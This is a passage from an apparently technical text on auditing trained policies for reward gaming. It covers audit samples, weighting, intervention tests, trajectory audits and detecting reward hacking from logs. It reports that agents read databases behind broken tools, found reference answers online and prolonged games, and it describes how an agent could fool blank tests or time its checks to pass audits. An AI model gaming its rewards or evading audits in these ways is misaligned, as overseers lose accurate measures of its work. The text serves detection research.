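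In their explanation, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies together form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and the angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree. Two rewards at an angle of zero rank all policies identically. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises the true reward too. Once training reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along it, which may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The risk of this increases with the angle and with the amount of optimisation.

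This suggests a rule for stopping early. The trainer stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour falls below

sin(θ) × ‖R‖,

where θ is the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, and ‖R‖ is the size of the proxy reward after removing parts that can't affect the ranking of policies. A similar pattern appears in the two-machine example, where the gain per unit of change in q falls from 0.28 at the start to 0.20 at the most accurate policy and to zero at the end. A threshold of 0.20 would stop training in the right place, but the designer couldn't choose it from the proxy scores alone.

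In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every decline, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall. If the designer sets θ too low, the decline can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive but reliable measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. For a sensing policy in the field, such a measure would have to include the true state at times when the policy was looking elsewhere.

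## Testing a trained policy with observations it did not choose

Outside a simulator, people know the true state only where someone measures it, and a trained sensing policy chooses most of the measurements. An audit therefore needs observations that the policy did not choose.

### What a policy's own log leaves out

As in the two-machine example, a log shows no errors for a machine that the monitor never checks. A longer log doesn't help, because a million readings of machine A contain no more evidence about machine B than ten do.

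Zhao and Scherer (2026), in *The Unexpired Plan*, measured a similar gap in simulated robots. The robots' controllers compute each short sequence of movements in many slow refinement steps. To save time, an accelerator reuses parts of an earlier computation if an internal quantity has changed little since then. The accelerator runs this test itself and logs the result only when it reuses something, so every logged result is a pass. On a set of ten tasks, one accelerator logged 161,000 reuses, all certified as safe, while the robots' success rate fell from 97% to 6%. When Zhao and Scherer recorded the test at every call to the controller, only 53.8% of the calls passed. A controller's own estimate of how well it was doing ranked the failures no better than chance.

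This study measured skipped computation rather than skipped observations, and nobody trained the accelerators to choose what to log. It illustrates how a selective log can look perfect during a near-total failure, but it is not evidence that trained sensing policies exploit such logs.

### Random looks that the policy does not see

An *independent audit sample* is a set of observations that are taken at times and places the policy did not choose and are not used to compute its reward. An auditor can collect one in four steps.

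1. Draw times and places at random from everything the system is supposed to cover.
2. Record the system's estimate just before each look.
3. Take the reading and compare it with that estimate.
4. Keep the reading away from the policy, its belief and its reward.

The policy must not be able to predict the auditor's checks. Otherwise it could check each machine just before the auditor does, and its estimates would be up to date only when tested. The auditor should also withhold its readings from the policy. If the policy received regular audit readings of machine A, it could use all its own checks on machine B, and its accuracy would fall when the audit ended.

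Suppose a policy's own readings contradict its estimates 2% of the time, but 100 random checks find 12 errors. The best estimate of the true error rate is then 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 20%. If the true rate were 2%, 100 random checks would find 12 or more errors only about one time in a million. If the 2% figure is right for the 80% of cases the policy covers, then an overall rate of 12% means the estimates for the other 20% are wrong about 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing for a machine with two states.

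An audit that finds no errors can still miss a real fault. After 100 observations without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3%. If a fault affects only 1% of cases, 100 random observations will miss it 37% of the time. The auditor can observe rare or neglected places more often, but must then correct the estimated error rate for the uneven sampling.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes choosing between versions of a search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. One version's accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 66.7% to 55.6% when it was retested on 500 questions. Verma gives the worst-case margin of error as 16.3 percentage points for 36 samples, 9.8 for 100 and 4.4 for 500. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours versions that were lucky, and the same happens when designers use an audit sample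 to choose between policies. They then need a new sample to measure the policy they chose.

### Weighting the readings a policy did take

If a policy chooses its observations partly at random, its own log is sometimes enough to test it. *Inverse-probability weighting* counts each reading 1/p times, where p is the probability that the policy would take it. A reading with a one-in-twenty chance of being taken is counted twenty times, to represent itself and nineteen similar readings that the policy did not take.

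Consider a monitor that watches 1,000 machines, most of them stable and some volatile. The table gives its expected results for one step.

| | Stable machines | Volatile machines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of a check | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Readings taken | 400 | 10 |
| Errors found | 8 | 5 |
| Weight of each reading | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated errors | 16 | 100 |

The unweighted log contains 13 errors in 410 readings, or 3.2%. Weighting the readings gives an estimate of 116 errors among 1,000 machines, or 11.6%, which is correct here. But most of that total comes from ten readings, and two more or two fewer errors among them would change the estimate by 4 percentage points.

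The method becomes unreliable as the smaller probability approaches zero. If the monitor checks each volatile machine with a probability of 0.001, about nine logs in ten will contain no errors from those machines, and the estimate will be about 1.6%. In the remaining logs, a single error will count 1,000 times and push the estimate above 100%. The average over many logs is still right, but no single log gives a usable estimate. If the monitor never checks volatile machines, even the average is wrong, and the auditor can't tell this from the calculation. Trained policies often take whichever action looks best every time, which gives all other actions a probability of zero. An auditor using weighting therefore has to make the policy act at random some of the time and record the probabilities.

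Weighting can also predict how a new sensing policy would perform, using data that an older policy collected. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for medical tests. A hospital has records of patients whose doctors chose the tests, and it wants to know how many wrong diagnoses an automated agent would make if the agent chose them instead.

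The answer depends on three assumptions. *Positivity* means the doctors sometimes made the choices that the agent would make for similar patients. *No unobserved confounding* means the doctors based their choices only on what the records contain. If a doctor orders a scan because a patient looks pale, and nobody records the paleness, the weights will be wrong. *No direct effect* means testing does not change the patient's health. A blood test usually satisfies this assumption, but an invasive heart scan can cause bleeding or infection.

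With enough coverage, either of the last two assumptions allows a valid estimate, though by different methods. If both fail, the records can't determine how the agent would perform. If both hold, the hospital needs less coverage, because a patient who had three tests can stand in for one who had only the first if the evaluator hides the other two results from the agent.

von Kleist and colleagues found that earlier evaluations often took shortcuts. Some filled in missing test results with averages. Others blocked the agent from ordering any test that was missing from a patient's record, without correcting for the effect on its choices. Both produce biased estimates, and in experiments with synthetic data such methods led to badly wrong conclusions about the agents. A companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023), adapts the weighting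 to facts that don't change over time. If the missing results depend on things nobody recorded, it has to be combined with other techniques for missing data.

### Running every sensor at once

An audit sample measures how often a policy is wrong but not why. The policy may have left a useful sensor off, or there may have been no useful sensor to run. An *always-on reference* helps separate these causes by running every sensor and passing all the readings to the same estimator. Errors that remain come from missing sensors, noise or the estimator. In the marina study, Starodubov and colleagues attributed most far-zone losses to poor coverage because the always-on reference lost the vessel about as often as the learned policy did.

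Only part of the difference between the policy and the reference comes from bad choices about what to observe. In the two-machine example, an always-on reference makes no errors, while a policy that always checks B makes 0.500 per step. The best regular schedule still makes 0.071 per step, because it can check only one machine at a time. Bad scheduling therefore accounts for 0.429 of the difference, and the limit of one check accounts for the other 0.071. To separate the two, a designer also has to test the best regular schedule with the same number of checks.

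The reference can be slow or impossible to obtain. In a network where many sensors share a few radio channels, running them all at once may be impossible. Zhao and Scherer tested the equivalent for their robots by running the full controller alongside the accelerated one at every step they checked. The combination ran at 0.71 to 0.97 times the speed of the unaccelerated controller, so the check took more time than the accelerator saved.

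An auditor who only wants an error rate can use the reference in short, randomly timed periods. If a system normally reads one of five sensors per step, reading all five on 1% of steps adds only 4% to the number of readings. Catching every error before it does harm would require checking every step.

Zhao and Scherer found a way to check every step with less computation. Their controllers plan several movements ahead but carry out only the first two before planning again, so the unused part of the last full plan can serve as a reference for the next few calls. They tested this on a task they added after finalizing the design, in which a robot inserts a peg into a tight hole. The accelerator alone lowered the success rate by 8.7 percentage points. Adding the check reduced that loss to 0.2 points, but it also reduced the speed-up from 4.60 times to 1.96 times.

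An accelerator that repeats the old plan agrees perfectly with this reference, however out of date the plan is, so Zhao and Scherer added a second check for repetition. An auditor who compared a monitor's estimate with the monitor's own last reading would likewise fail to notice when the monitor was just repeating an outdated reading.

### Changing what the policy observed

A policy can choose good observations and then ignore them. An *intervention test* checks for this by altering what the system observed, keeping everything else fixed, and measuring how much the system's answers change. The table lists four common versions.

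| Test | What the tester changes | What a changed answer suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Removes the content | The answer depended on some of the content | The system may be reacting to the blank itself |
| Shuffle | Changes the order | The answer depended on the order | The content is all still there |
| Contradict | Replaces the decisive fact with a different one | The answer depended on that fact, if it changes to match | A sensible system may distrust one odd source |
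| Swap | Inserts an observation from another case | The answer depended on this case's observation | The mismatch may be obvious |

Replying "Unknown" to the medical agents was a blank test, and reordering video frames was a shuffle test. Contradiction is usually the most informative test because the tester knows which new answer to expect. If the tester changes a film director's birthplace on a page from Lyon to Marseille, an agent that relies on the page should answer Marseille. An agent that answers Paris has reacted to the change but has not used the new evidence.

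Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the tester should also run each case twice without changing anything. If 30% of answers change after a swap but 10% change between identical runs, the swap accounts for about 20 percentage points. The tester should report accuracy as well, since a system can change many answers from one wrong option to another.

An answer that doesn't change when a source is removed is harder to interpret. Suppose two cameras see the same vessel, and the estimate of its position depends entirely on them. Blanking either camera barely changes the estimate, so the tester would discover the dependence only by blanking both. Five sources can be removed in 31 combinations, so a practical test might involve removing each source alone, then all the sources that contain the same fact, then everything.

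Memory can also make evidence redundant. An agent that already knows the director's birthplace may read the page, find that it agrees, and give the same answer it would have given without the page. A blank test can't distinguish this from ignoring the page. Changing the birthplace on the page may help, but an agent with good reason to trust its memory might still reject the altered version. Questions about invented people or recent events work better because the agent can't know the answers in advance.

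If the test becomes part of the reward, it becomes another proxy that the agent can game. For example, an agent might answer four-choice questions from memory and be right 60% of the time. If the trainer sometimes blanks the evidence and rewards the agent for changing its answer, the agent can learn to give its remembered answer when text is present and one of the other three options when the text is blank. Blanking the text then always changes the agent's answer and lowers its accuracy from 60% to about 13%. By both measures the agent seems to depend heavily on the evidence, although it never uses what the text says.

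A contradiction test would expose this agent, unless the trainer had also used contradictions in the reward. An auditor should therefore keep at least one kind of intervention out of training, and check that answers change in the direction the new evidence supports.

### Reading complete records of what agents did

A *trajectory audit* examines the complete record of an earlier run, including every query, tool call and result, so it doesn't require running the system again as intervention tests do. Verma recommends this for search agents because the reward can't show when an agent is exploiting it. In one of Verma's training runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's log records each query, the documents it returned, whether the answer is based on them, whether the agent repeated itself, and what kind of error it made. For one set of questions, these records showed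 that many errors were imprecise answers drawn from the right documents, while for another they pointed to failed searches.

The log for a sensing policy also needs to record which sources the policy could have checked but didn't, and the probability it gave to each choice. An auditor needs the unchecked sources to see what the policy neglected, and the probabilities to weight the readings.

*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes an audit of Occamy-1.0, a model for long office tasks. Automatic detectors first look for signs such as tampering with files or unusually high rewards for little work. A reviewer then reads each trajectory in the context of its task, and a second, independent reviewer checks every suspicious case. Finally, the team compares high-risk judgements with the raw sequence of tool calls. The team confirms a case only if it can link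 a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

The team confirmed four cases of reward gaming in 4,352 trajectories, all from repeated attempts at the same task. It concluded that the gaming came mainly from defects in tasks and evaluation systems rather than from strategic deception by the model. The result fits that explanation, but the four cases are closer to a single observation than to four independent ones because they share a task.

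The count is also a minimum. Auditors could estimate how many cases they missed by examining a random sample of the cleared trajectories more thoroughly. If they checked 300 and found nothing, the true rate among cleared trajectories could still be about 1%, or some 43 cases. The audit also counts only deliberate-looking actions that affect the evaluation, so it would clear a monitor whose fault is that it never checks machine B.

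The Accio Team also found that the choice of tasks can introduce gaming into training. Some tasks were impossible as written because a required tool did not work, but agents occasionally succeeded by reading the database behind the tool. A filter that selected tasks by success rate would classify such a task as difficult but possible, and reinforcement learning would then reward the shortcut. Other agents found the reference answers in public datasets online. The team now applies the same access limits and audits during task selection as during training.

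### Detecting gaming from logs alone

To test whether they can tell from logs when gaming begins, researchers need training runs in which they already know when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such runs by planting a bias in a language-model judge. The judge gave a bonus to answers with a particular feature, such as self-praise, and the researchers separately recorded the score without the bonus. Gaming began in six of eight settings, at steps ranging from 68 to 478.

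The detectors received the prompts, answers, scoring criteria and total scores, but not the bonus. Monitors that judged each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs. An agent that could compare early and late answers and run its own calculations found it in all six, and its estimates of when the gaming began were off by an average of 20 steps. Gradual changes in style are easier to see across checkpoints than in any single answer. Because all six runs contained gaming, this comparison did not measure false alarms.

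*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) addresses the harder question of whether someone reading a log can tell gaming from an ordinary change in behaviour. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a hidden word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The experimenter trained a small language model on flawed rewards for finding letters, and measured the true objective by how often and how quickly the model solved the puzzle.

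Seven attempts to produce gaming by reinforcement learning failed. In the early runs, exploiting the reward earned only 0.03 or 0.04 more than playing well, and some of the trained models became better players. For the sixth run, the experimenter changed the reward so that a player who prolonged the game could earn about 3.3 points instead of 2. The model started prolonging games partway through training but had stopped by the end. The seventh run removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, which made no difference. Rewards that favored exploitation over good play therefore did not lead to lasting gaming, at least for one small model with one run per setting.

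To make policies that gamed the reward, the experimenter then trained the model to imitate a scripted player. One of these policies raised the proxy from 0.390 to 0.527 while the true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. It also solved 64.5% of puzzles, up from 53.0%, but took longer over them, so anyone tracking only the share solved would have seen an improvement. An earlier candidate had seemed to lower the true score by 0.051, but two repeats with a fairer comparison gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and the experimenter withdrew the claim.

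To test detection, the experimenter logged 2,000 games by an honest policy that chose a random word 15% of the time, then weighted the games to predict other policies' proxy scores. Each guess multiplies a game's weight by the new policy's probability of choosing that word divided by the honest policy's. If those probabilities are 0.5 and about 0.001, one guess multiplies the weight by about 500, and two such guesses multiply it by about 250,000. A few games can then outweigh all the others. The *effective sample size* measures this as the share of logged games that effectively contribute to the weighted estimate.

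| Policy | Effective sample size | Proxy predicted from the log | Proxy measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly changed, honest | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Much better, honest | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Gaming, solves more puzzles | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |

The effective sample size was 0.00 for all three gaming policies tested, but it also fell below the reliability threshold of 0.05 for the much better player. A low value therefore indicates that a policy has moved far from the logged behaviour, whether for good or bad reasons. The experimenter also compared a gaming policy with an honest one whose weights varied by a similar amount. None of six statistics met a criterion, set in advance, for responding to gaming rather than to distance from the logged behaviour.

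Another measure, how often a policy picks words that the honest policy would choose almost only by random exploration, looked more promising. The share was at most 5% for the honest policies and 15% or 16% for the gaming ones. But it was 12% for the withdrawn candidate, which had not lowered the true score, and the experimenter did not test a policy that games its reward with familiar words. The experimenter still judged each policy by having it play new games and scoring them by the true objective.
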